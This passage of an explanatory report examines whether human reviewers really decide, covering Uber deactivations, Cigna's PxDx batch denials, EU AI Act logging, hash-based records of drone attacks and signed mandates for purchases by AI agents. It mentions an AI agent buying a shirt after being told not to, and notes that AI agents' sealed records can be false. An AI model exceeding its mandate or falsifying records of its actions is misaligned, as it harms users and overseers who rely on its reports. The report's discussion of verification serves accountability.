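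A company that can show that a person took part in the decision escapes the ban and some of the duty to explain, so it has a reason to involve an employee even if that employee does very little. European privacy regulators anticipated this, and their guidance requires human intervention to be more than symbolic, according to lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog. The guidance calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

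In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Schufa, a German credit bureau. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan.

### What Uber said its staff did

Four drivers received notices that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that they lost a significant part of their income and that Uber had not contacted them personally. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud. It said members of a specialist risk team then investigated under internal protocols, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

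The District Court of Amsterdam accepted Uber's claim that a person had made the decisions in March 2021. Two weeks earlier, it had declared in another case that Uber's deactivations were automated. Uber had not appeared in court to defend that case, so the earlier ruling is weak evidence of what its staff did.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the March decision. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers), so the decisions counted as solely automated. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, notes that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence on the facts. Another company with better evidence could still use that defence.

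Uber's evidence was mainly a description of its procedure, much like the Israeli military's description of its seven stages of targeting. A real review would probably leave some trace in the driver's file, such as a note on why an innocent explanation didn't fit, or a question to the driver. Uber could also have shown how often its two reviewers disagreed or cleared a driver the software had flagged.

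### Who had to prove it

Article 150 of the Dutch code of civil procedure normally requires a party that relies on a fact to prove it. Applied strictly, this rule would have required the drivers to prove that nobody at Uber had properly reviewed their cases, even though they had no access to the risk team, its screens or its notes.

After the ruling, Zwenneblog (2023) published slides that included the question of whether the court had partly reversed the burden of proof. A less dramatic reading is possible, because Dutch courts can expect a party to support its denial in more detail when it alone holds the facts. The drivers gave reasons to think that software had made the decisions, Uber denied it, and the court found that the denial lacked enough detail. The GDPR similarly requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles.

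Either way, the result seems right for this kind of dispute, because a company that carried out a real review can usually prove it easily, while a driver can hardly ever prove that a review in another country did not happen. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep good records, since they lose if they have none.

### The penalty for not explaining

Once the court found that the decisions were automated, the drivers were entitled to an explanation. Eurofound reports that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. A company may reasonably fear that fraudsters will learn from such an explanation, but that fear can't justify telling a dismissed driver nothing.

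Six months later, Uber still had not given two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, what the court had ordered. In October 2023 the district court told Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped to bring the case. ADCU also reports that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business. The union has an interest in the case, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) carries a news report with the same figures.

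A later case concerns decisions that Uber makes far more often. In a Dutch collective action from 2026, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks Article 22 when its systems set a driver's pay for each ride and choose who is offered it. Staff could not review every fare before a driver sees it, so the case will probably depend less on what human reviewers did than on whether a single fare affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

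### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In many US states, an insurer may not refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. Cigna calls these doctors medical directors. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", for some of these reviews.

Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. When a bill arrives, its PxDx software compares the code for the procedure with the code for the diagnosis. If the two don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs a whole batch electronically. The patient gets a letter with a doctor's name at the bottom. PxDx is much simpler than Maven or Lavender, and many people wouldn't call it AI, but it raises the same question about what the person signing has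 decided.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards that listed them by name. Cheryl Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, Richard Capek more than 80,000 and Paul Rossi more than 63,000. None of the three responded to ProPublica. A reader who distrusts the average of 1.2 seconds can use Dopke's total instead. Two months contain about 320 working hours, so she had less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else. This limit is more reliable than the 20 seconds in the Lavender case, which one officer estimated from memory.

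One weakness in the records is that the column with these totals was headed only "PxDx", so ProPublica relied on former doctors to establish that it counted denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said on the record that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Muney defends PxDx and thinks it has saved billions of dollars, so he had no obvious motive to make it look worse than it was.

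### A valid signature on an unread file

One of Dopke's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose own physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The letter identified the test and named Dopke, whose position entitled her to deny the claim. The investigator in the case of Colonel X would have wanted this kind of information. Cigna could answer every question about the authorisation except whether Dopke had exercised any judgement, and a patient could not tell from the letter.

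The signature was still useful to Cigna, because without it the company would have found it much harder to argue that a doctor had made the decision. A former executive who helped conceive the program said that his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved it.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient would usually need the test to document one. That doctor seems to have looked at the file, so a person probably did make this decision, though it was a bad one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid for it.

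Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate held for the 300,000 denials, no one opened the file for about 285,000 of them.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right codes. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reprints a later statement that describes PxDx as a simple process for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna added that patients have already been treated by the time of the review, that most pay nothing extra after a denial, and that the federal agency that runs Medicare has used similar processes.

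Some of this is fair. Refusing to pay after treatment does less harm than refusing the treatment, and matching codes is a sensible way to approve claims quickly, since people rarely object when a computer pays a valid bill. But the comparison with Medicare is weak because, according to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic checks stop wrongly coded claims and do not reject any on medical grounds. Cigna's planning also conflicts with the idea that PxDx is mainly for paying people faster. In 2014 it considered adding to PxDx a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. It went ahead, having estimated that the change would let it turn down more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

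The argument over the word "algorithm" matters less than either side suggests. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Patients would have the same complaint if a clerk had compared the codes with a printed list and a doctor had signed the results without reading them.

### The lawsuits up to late 2026

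Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because doctors were the ones who used PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in March 2025. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he wrote that Cigna read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. The ruling treats a promise that a person will decide as requiring that person to think through the decision as well as approve it. But Drozd was deciding only whether the case could go on, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations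 are true. He made no finding that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. All the plaintiffs lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of them, including Kisting-Leung, also lost their claims about PxDx. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that these three had no such letters, so PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence, and the court accepted Kessel's account.

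Her reasoning is sound only if Cigna sends a letter every time, the same condition that Zhao sets for a missing approval. The three patients could hardly have tested this, because they had to contest the point before Cigna had handed over its documents. They lost in California because they could not disprove Cigna's account of its procedure, whereas Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not support its own account, although Kessel's account was more specific than Uber's.

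Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, mentioned in his complaint a 2016 denial letter that named PxDx, and the court held that some of his claims were therefore filed too late. Cigna then denied, in its answer to the complaint, that it had sent him a letter of that date about that treatment. His claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members survived, because a person can receive such a letter without knowing what PxDx is.

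By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed that month, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. It proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a class of patients. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut, listed in Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), shares the witness interviews. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that a third plaintiff, Paige Van Pelt, withdrew her suit.

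As with Colonel X's refusals, the most useful number in those 2.1 million pages would be how many claims doctors such as Dopke took out of a batch and paid.

### Two people and a log under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a rule meant to prevent this kind of dispute, but only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a watch list. Article 14(5) forbids the organisation using the system to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the main users of these systems, so the waiver could cover many of the uses the rule was written for.

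Article 12(3) requires that the system be able to log the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Neither provision applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and other stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act also has a grace period for some existing systems, so certain cameras may run without these logs for longer.

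The organisations that supply and use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and national authorities can demand them. The Act gives a person whom the system wrongly identified no right to see the log, only a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affected them. They may not be able to get the names through privacy law either. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer generally had no right to learn which employees had looked at his data, unless he needed this to exercise his rights. The victim of a false match may therefore learn that two people confirmed it, but need a court to find out who they were.

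The Act's six-month minimum for keeping records is also short. ProPublica published its article more than a year after the denials on Dopke's scorecard. If Cigna had kept its records for only six months, it could have deleted them before the article appeared.

Suppose a log shows that a search ran from 14:00 to 14:03 and lists Officers P and Q as the people who verified the match. If nobody has altered the log or shared a password, it establishes who confirmed the match and roughly when, but not whether they studied the two faces or whether Q saw P's answer before giving one. The best evidence of judgement would be a separate time for each confirmation and a count of the matches the officers rejected, but the Act doesn't require the log to include either. Checking whether the police then stopped the right person would require a different record.

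Most of the value of the second check depends on the two officers working separately. If each officer misses one false match in ten, and they work independently, both will miss one in 100. If Q agrees with P half the time and checks properly the other half, both will miss about one in 18. If Q always agrees, both will miss one in ten, the same as P alone. Uber also said that two people had to agree, and the appeal court was not convinced.

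### What courts, regulators and journalists can compel

Journalists can't force anyone to provide evidence. ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees who were willing to talk, and Cigna repeatedly declined to answer further questions. Yet ProPublica published the names and totals four months before the California patients sued, and Rentsch says he learned about PxDx from the article. Reporters can also publish what they find, but readers have to trust that the reporters understood a spreadsheet the public hasn't seen.

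Regulators can demand records from companies they supervise without waiting for a victim who knows what happened, but they have to decide to investigate. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not established what the doctors did. A committee of the US House of Representatives went further and asked Cigna for the number of denials by each medical director and for its legal memos on PxDx.

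Courts have the strongest powers, since they can order a company to produce files, make its staff testify under oath and fine it for each day of delay. Another insurer, UnitedHealth, has also had to turn over internal information in a similar suit over an algorithm, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. But a court acts only when somebody with a valid claim sues in time, and the lawyers may be the only outsiders who see the evidence. In September 2025 the California court approved a protective order, which is the usual way to keep a company's documents confidential during a case. If the trial starts on schedule, a jury or judge will first hear the evidence about Dopke's denials almost six years after she signed them.

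## The glass-box proposal for recording human control of attacks

The Cigna patients needed a court to get records the company had kept for its own purposes. An armed force could instead agree in advance to record who controlled each attack, in a form it could not secretly change later. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to do this for armed drones and other remotely operated weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Both are physicists and members of ICRAC. Altmann restated the scheme in his 2024 article.

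The scheme would give outside observers much better evidence of when an operator approved an attack than anyone has had for Minab, Gaza or Libya. But it would provide weaker evidence that the operator made a real decision, and a state could defeat it by keeping some attacks out of the system. No armed force appears to have tried the scheme.

### Checking each attack instead of the weapon

Nobody can confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) therefore suggested requiring states to prove that a person controlled each attack their drones made, rather than that the drones lack an autonomous mode.

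The treaty Gubrud and Altmann have in mind would require a person to select every target and decide to attack it, so merely supervising a system that makes these choices itself (being "on the loop") would not be enough. The main exception is for systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells when nobody could react in time. Even these would have to wait for a human decision whenever there was time for one, and they could never attack people autonomously.

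### How the boxes work

The scheme uses two kinds of recorder. A "black box" holds the full record of an attack, which stays secret and in the state's hands. A "glass box" holds only a hash of that record and a time, and gets its name from its design, which anyone may examine. For a single attack, the steps are:

1. Keys: the operator and the commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon does not work without the keys.
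2. Station record: the control station records the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and both identity codes. Call this record R.
3. Seal: the station's glass box stores the hash of the record, H(R), with the time of the command to attack.
4. Weapon record: the weapon keeps its own record, and its glass box stores the time of the launch or shot and a hash of the weapon's data.
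5. Link: the station sends H(R) and its time to the weapon, where the second glass box stores them too.
6. Collection: a treaty body downloads the hashes and times during inspections, or more often through a secure link to a national server.
7. Check: months later, the treaty body asks for some of the full records, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the ones it already holds.

Altmann expects a delay of not much more than a year, by which time a record should no longer help an enemy. He thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and would only need to add the glass boxes and some standard software. His view of the cost is plausible for a large drone that flies for years, but less so for one that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

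An enemy that stole the treaty body's collection could not reconstruct any video from the hashes. But the collection would be slightly less harmless than Gubrud and Altmann suggest, because its timestamps could show how often and at what hours each station attacked.

### An example with times

Suppose Captain Y operates a drone under the authority of Colonel X. All the details are invented, including the hashes, which are shortened to four characters.

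| Time | Event | What the boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:30 | Y's screen shows a truck carrying a rocket launcher | Station's black box: the screen and sensor data |
| 14:03:05 | Y marks the truck as the target | Station's black box: the selection and Y's hands |
| 14:03:52 | Y gives the command to fire | Station's black box: the command and the codes of X and Y. Station's glass box: the time |
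| 14:03:53 | The drone launches a missile | Drone's black box: the launch. Drone's glass box: the time and a hash of the drone's data |
| 14:03:57 | The station closes R and sends its hash to the drone | Both glass boxes: 7c1e, with the time 14:03:52 |

Ten months later the treaty body asks for R. The ministry hands it over, the body computes 7c1e, and the hashes match.

Suppose Y had not finished his training, and the ministry tries to hide this by replacing his code, 417, with a qualified operator's code, 471. The altered record gives b05a, which does not match. An examiner can tell that the record has changed since the attack, but not which part. A single faulty bit on the ministry's disk would also produce a mismatch, so an honest state would want a backup.

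The ministry could try adding invisible changes to the false record until its hash matched the original. With a full 256-bit hash, this would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, a number with 78 digits. The ministry could also try to replace the hash in the station's glass box, but the drone would still have the original, and so would the treaty body after the first download.

The two times must also be in the right order, because a command sent at 14:03:52 could not have caused a launch at 14:03:50. With only a second between command and launch, the two clocks have to agree very closely. If the drone's clock were two seconds behind, a properly authorised attack would look autonomous. If it were two seconds ahead, the drone could fire by itself and a person could approve the shot a second later, and the records would still show the command first.

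A weapon that destroys itself in the attack, such as the Kargu-2, leaves no box from which to download data. In Altmann's variant, the weapon sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes. This makes the scheme much weaker, because the state then holds all the evidence in one place. Jamming may also cut the link before the last data arrive, and those are the data an investigator would most want.

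### How many records to check

The treaty body could pick records at random, or ask about a particular attack that looked suspicious, for example because the weapon reacted faster than a person could. Random checks can work well even if they cover only a small share of the records.

Suppose a state has recorded 1,000 attacks, of which 20 lacked human control, and the treaty body examines 100. The chance that the first record it draws is a proper one is 980 in 1,000. If so, the chance for the second is 979 in 999, and so on for 100 draws:

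980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 881/901 ≈ 0.12

A sample of 100 therefore has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 attacks that lacked human control. The chance falls to about 64% with a sample of 50 and rises to about 99% with a sample of 200. If five attacks lacked human control, a sample of 100 would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

These figures assume that all 1,000 attacks are on the list and that the state hands over every record the body asks for. The body must also choose the records itself, after receiving the hashes. Otherwise, the state could prepare the records it knew inspectors would see.

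The biggest assumption is that an examiner who draws a bad record will recognise it. If the state has disguised the 20 records so well that examiners spot only half of those they see, the chance of catching at least one drops from 88% to about 64%. If they spot one in ten, the chance is about 18%. A larger sample helps only if examiners can sometimes tell a false record from a true one.

### What the hashes prove and what inspectors must add

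A proposal for nuclear disarmament separates these two tasks. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) suggested that North Korea could hand over the hash of a full list of its nuclear sites and reveal the sites one at a time. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the list. Inspectors would have to visit the revealed sites to check that the entries were correct, and suspicious unlisted places to check that the list was complete.

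Records of attacks need the same two checks. The table applies them to the six questions about an authorisation.

| Question | What matching hashes and times show | What inspectors must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The record has contained the same two identity codes since the attack | Who was holding the keys |
| Authority | The commander's code has not changed | Whether the orders in force let that commander approve the attack |
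| Action | The recorded target has not changed | Whether the recording shows the real scene |
| Time | The command came before the launch, if the clocks were right | Whether the clocks were right, and when the commander gave approval |
| Judgement | The recording of the screen and controls has not changed | Whether the operator understood the scene and could refuse |
| Link | The drone and the station were in contact around the time of the launch | What the missile hit |

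Gubrud and Altmann say it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. If Captain Y lent his key to a sergeant, every hash would still match. The camera on the controls would show the sergeant's hands, which might help if the two men's hands looked very different. A fingerprint reader or a view of the operator's face would provide better evidence.

The commander's role is even less certain. His code shows that the attack took place under his key, but he may have inserted the key at the start of the shift, before any target appeared. An investigator trying to establish that the commander authorised a particular strike would want a separate, timestamped entry for his approval of the target.

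### Staged recordings

If software chose the truck and the station stored old footage of an officer pressing a button, the hashes would still match ten months later. Experiments with AI agents' records have also shown that a sealed record can be false. The glass box's open design does not prevent false records, because the box receives only the data that the state's own equipment sends it.

Philippe and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which inspectors supply a random number that the state must include in the data before hashing it. This proves that the state made the hash after it received the number. A treaty body could send each control station a new number every morning, and the station could display it in view of the camera, so old footage would show the wrong number. A state could still edit the number into old footage or generate the whole video with AI. But if the drone's glass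 box recorded when the hash arrived, the state's software would have to finish within seconds.

Examiners could also compare the recording with other evidence, such as a satellite image showing whether a truck was on that road at 14:03. They could interview the operator and check whether the same footage appears in two records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends staff interviews and whistleblower programmes for checking large AI data centres, and notes that the success of these methods depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal or convincing they are. Faking the recording of one attack might take a technician and an officer, but faking hundreds at many stations would probably involve enough people for someone to talk.

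### Attacks that never enter the system

The scheme requires states to register all their remotely operated weapons, so the simplest way to cheat is to leave some unregistered. A workshop can turn a civilian drone into a weapon, and no inspector would see it. An enemy that recovered a drone without a glass box would have good evidence of a violation, if it could show whose drone it was. A drone that blew up on its target might leave no such evidence.

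A state could also use a registered weapon and delete the entry. The published outlines do not number entries consecutively, but this would be easy to add, and an inspector who found entry 313 directly after entry 311 would know that one was missing. She could also count ammunition. If a unit had received 40 missiles and still had 31, its glass boxes should show nine launches. Some gaps would be innocent, since an enemy may shoot down a drone before anyone has downloaded its log. Under Zhao's rule for incomplete logs, the verdict on those attacks would be "undecidable".

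Finding the right entry for a known explosion is hard because each entry contains a time but no place. In a war with 1,000 such attacks a day, one occurs every 86 seconds on average. If villagers reported a strike at about 14:04, the treaty body would probably find an entry close to that time whether or not the state had recorded that strike. The state could then produce the record of another attack, and examiners would have to notice that its video showed a different road.

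The North Korean proposal suggests a solution. Philippe and colleagues divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and have the state make an entry for each one. They expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site, so the state also commits itself to the claim that the rest are empty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require an entry for every square of a war zone for every hour. A grid of that size would need about 3.6 million entries a day, which an ordinary computer could hash in seconds. When a missile hit a village, the treaty body would ask the state to open the entry for that square and hour. If the entry read "no attack", the state would have made a false declaration that it could no longer change.

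### An operator with no real choice

Gubrud and Altmann set demanding standards for the commander and the operator. The commander must have enough information to tell fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm "without relying on machine assessment", and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must refuse to use a system that does not give reliable control over what it attacks. They also suggest requiring one deliberate action to select a target whenever there is any doubt about which one is meant, and another to attack it.

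These rules would exclude much of what armed forces now do with AI. A commander who picked a target from a list produced by Maven or Lavender, for example, would be relying on machine assessment. The proposal also calls for the commander to work without any preprocessing of raw data, which is hard to take literally, since a digital camera processes its data before anyone sees a picture.

An observer could still learn a lot about Y's judgement from the recording. If a target appeared on his screen at 14:03:50 and he fired at 14:03:52, he cannot have studied it for long. If a warning that the intelligence was out of date stayed on the screen for a minute, he had a chance to read it. But an officer who spends two minutes on every target may be under orders never to refuse one, and the recording would look the same as if he were free to refuse.

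The scheme also creates an entry only when a weapon attacks, so the treaty body would never learn how often operators rejected a target. Adding entries for rejected targets would be an easy fix.

At Minab, recording the moment of launch would have been of little use, because the important decisions came earlier. To capture them, the armed forces would have to record the planning software in the same way, including what it showed the officer who approved the school as a target.

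### Refusing to hand over the data

A state that has published a hash can still refuse to produce the record behind it. Baker and colleagues describe two ways an agreement can deal with a refusal. It can let other states presume that the refusal hides a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or it can make the refusal itself a violation. The second is easier to apply because nobody has to guess what the record contained.

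A state at war would often have a good excuse for missing records, since an enemy might really have bombed its archive. If it destroyed the 20 incriminating records in the earlier example and blamed a fire, a random sample of 100 would include two of them on average, and so small a loss could seem accidental. A treaty could make the excuse less believable by requiring states to keep copies in two distant places and setting a limit on losses.

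Some refusals would come from a reasonable fear of revealing how well a drone's sensors work. Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to disclose only selected details, but with a single hash over the whole record, the treaty body has to see everything to recompute it. Philippe and colleagues solve this with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Suppose a record has four parts:

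- A: the video
- B: the commands
- C: the identity codes
- D: the times

The state hashes each part, then hashes the results for A and B together and those for C and D together. It hashes those two results to get the top hash, which it deposits. To prove the times later, it hands over D, the hash of C and the combined hash of A and B. The treaty body can compute the top hash from these without seeing the video or learning anyone's identity. Each part needs its own random number so nobody can guess a short identity code from its hash.

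### Inspecting code and hardware beforehand

Some researchers believe inspectors could learn more from a weapon before it attacks than Altmann thinks they could. Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification* that inspectors can find out whether AI can fire a drone's weapons by reading only the part of its software that releases them and checking where that part's instructions come from.

His plan divides a drone into "quarantine zones", which the owner keeps secret, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. The inspectors assume that AI controls everything in a quarantine zone. The weapon release system would be a verification zone, with a small program called a checkpoint between it and the rest of the drone. The drone passes if the checkpoint accepts firing instructions only from the human operator's controls, and fails if they could come from a quarantine zone.

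This would make inspection much less intrusive, since the inspectors would never see the navigation or fuel software. Mittelsteadt accepts that many current systems are too interconnected to divide like this, so states would have to design new ones. A checkpoint can confirm that an instruction came from the operator's console, but not that a person sent it, because a program at the console could send the same signal as a person pressing the button. In one of his examples, the checkpoint also accepts target coordinates from a navigation AI and blocks it only from firing, which could reduce the operator's role to approving the AI's target.

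Inspectors could detect later changes to the code by keeping a hash of the version they had read and comparing it at the next visit, or by fitting a device that regularly broadcast the current hash. Either method would flag every change, including legitimate updates, which an army at war may make to its drones every few weeks. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor trained to recognise the faint radio emissions a drone's electronics give off when they run the approved code, and to report unfamiliar patterns. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits and radar jamming also change the emissions, so a sensor on a battlefield could raise many false alarms.

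Looking for AI chips is quicker, but Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first check, because a small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor.

### Chips that require a person's approval

A chip might go further and block a drone attack that no human has approved. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a second processor that checks what the main one does. The second processor could let a state prove that its drones are set to require a human in the loop, or it could enforce the setting. Proof alone would be less reassuring, because the state could stop providing it and change the setting at any moment.

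Aarne and Petrie call the enforcement idea "quite speculative". Someone would first have to turn "a human in the loop" into a rule that a chip can check. The owner would also have to be unable to swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and other states would need to confirm this without learning too much about the drone. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily tell whether a drone was dropping packages or bombs.

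Other states would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one chip in 1,000, which they calculate would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. By the same formula, the chance of catching a batch of 100 would be less than 10%, even though 100 drones with doctored chips could do a lot of damage.

Even a perfect chip of this kind would show only that the drone had received an approval signal before it attacked. It would not identify the sender or record what the sender had seen. The approaches would work better together, because an inspected release system would make it much harder to launch an unrecorded attack.

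### The dispute over whether anyone can verify a ban

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it thought nobody could check compliance. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* states that there is "no feasible technical manner" for states to show one another whether a weapon is autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, which states would be unlikely to grant. The commission called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

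Altmann agrees that inspection in advance has this problem, but replies that checking each attack afterwards avoids it. He adds that governments have sometimes complained about verification to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Verification was a major issue when the US Senate debated and rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The US National Academies later published two studies of the technical questions, and the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

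The two positions are closer than they sound, because NSCAI also recommended research into weapons that produce "authenticatable records of operation", which international inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. This is nearly the same as the glass-box scheme Gubrud and Altmann had published eight years earlier.

They differ more over what a person has to approve. The commission holds that someone who authorises an attack on a group of targets remains accountable while the weapon completes the remaining steps on its own. It considers explicit approval of every step unrealistic and warns that requiring it could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. Under the commission's standard, one approval could cover twelve launches against a tank formation, and the treaty body would need a definition of the group to judge whether the twelfth launch complied.

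The commission's argument about preparations for a major war is stronger than Gubrud and Altmann's. A state could record every attack honestly for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready for the first day of a larger conflict. Gubrud and Altmann answer that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That seems right for large swarms, but less so for a software setting that engineers could test mostly in simulation.

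Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, thought verification should reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond effectively. A check made as much as a year after an attack would fail that test. The delay matters much less to an investigator who wants to know who authorised a strike. The Minab mission would have learned a great deal from a sealed record of the approval, even a year late.

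### What nobody has tested

Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 outline initial thinking. Eleven years later, Altmann was still calling for basic development work. He wanted engineers to build the glass boxes, the software and the links to a treaty body, and to test them in simulations. He also wanted rules for weapons that destroy themselves, a study of how to include automatic close-in defences, and systematic research into cheating.

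Tests on real weapons would need the cooperation of states. Altmann cites the UK-Norway Initiative as one model, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. No comparable exercise for drones appears to have taken place.

No treaty body exists to run the scheme either. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a firm commitment to limit autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

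States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and later confirm that a recording was authentic. One armed force could start on its own by depositing a hash with the intermediary for every drone attack as it happened. It would have to include attacks it might regret, because hashes for only its best-documented strikes would prove very little about the rest.

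## Signed mandates for purchases made by AI agents

The glass boxes have only been proposed, but payment companies have written working software for a similar problem. When an AI agent orders shoes from a shop that has never dealt with its user, the shop wants proof that the user agreed to the purchase. Google, Mastercard and others want the user to sign a mandate that states what the agent may buy. The shop and the bank can then check the mandate themselves.

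A mandate is good evidence of which key approved a purchase, on what terms and when, but much weaker evidence that the user understood those terms. Mandates work best when a bank can vouch for the user's key. They would work less well for armed forces, which know who their officers are but do not vouch for them to outsiders.

### What ordinary payment records leave out

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. If the agent used a general permission that the user gave weeks earlier, the shop could not have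 known about that day's restriction.

Merchants, card issuers and payment networks do not normally exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request to the final purchase.

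### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

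Either kind can be closed or open. A closed mandate approves one particular basket or payment. An open mandate sets conditions that a later purchase must meet, such as a list of shops or a maximum price.

The shop signs the basket, including the price, before anyone approves it. Both closed mandates contain a hash of that signed basket, so a thief cannot use a stolen payment mandate to pay for something else.

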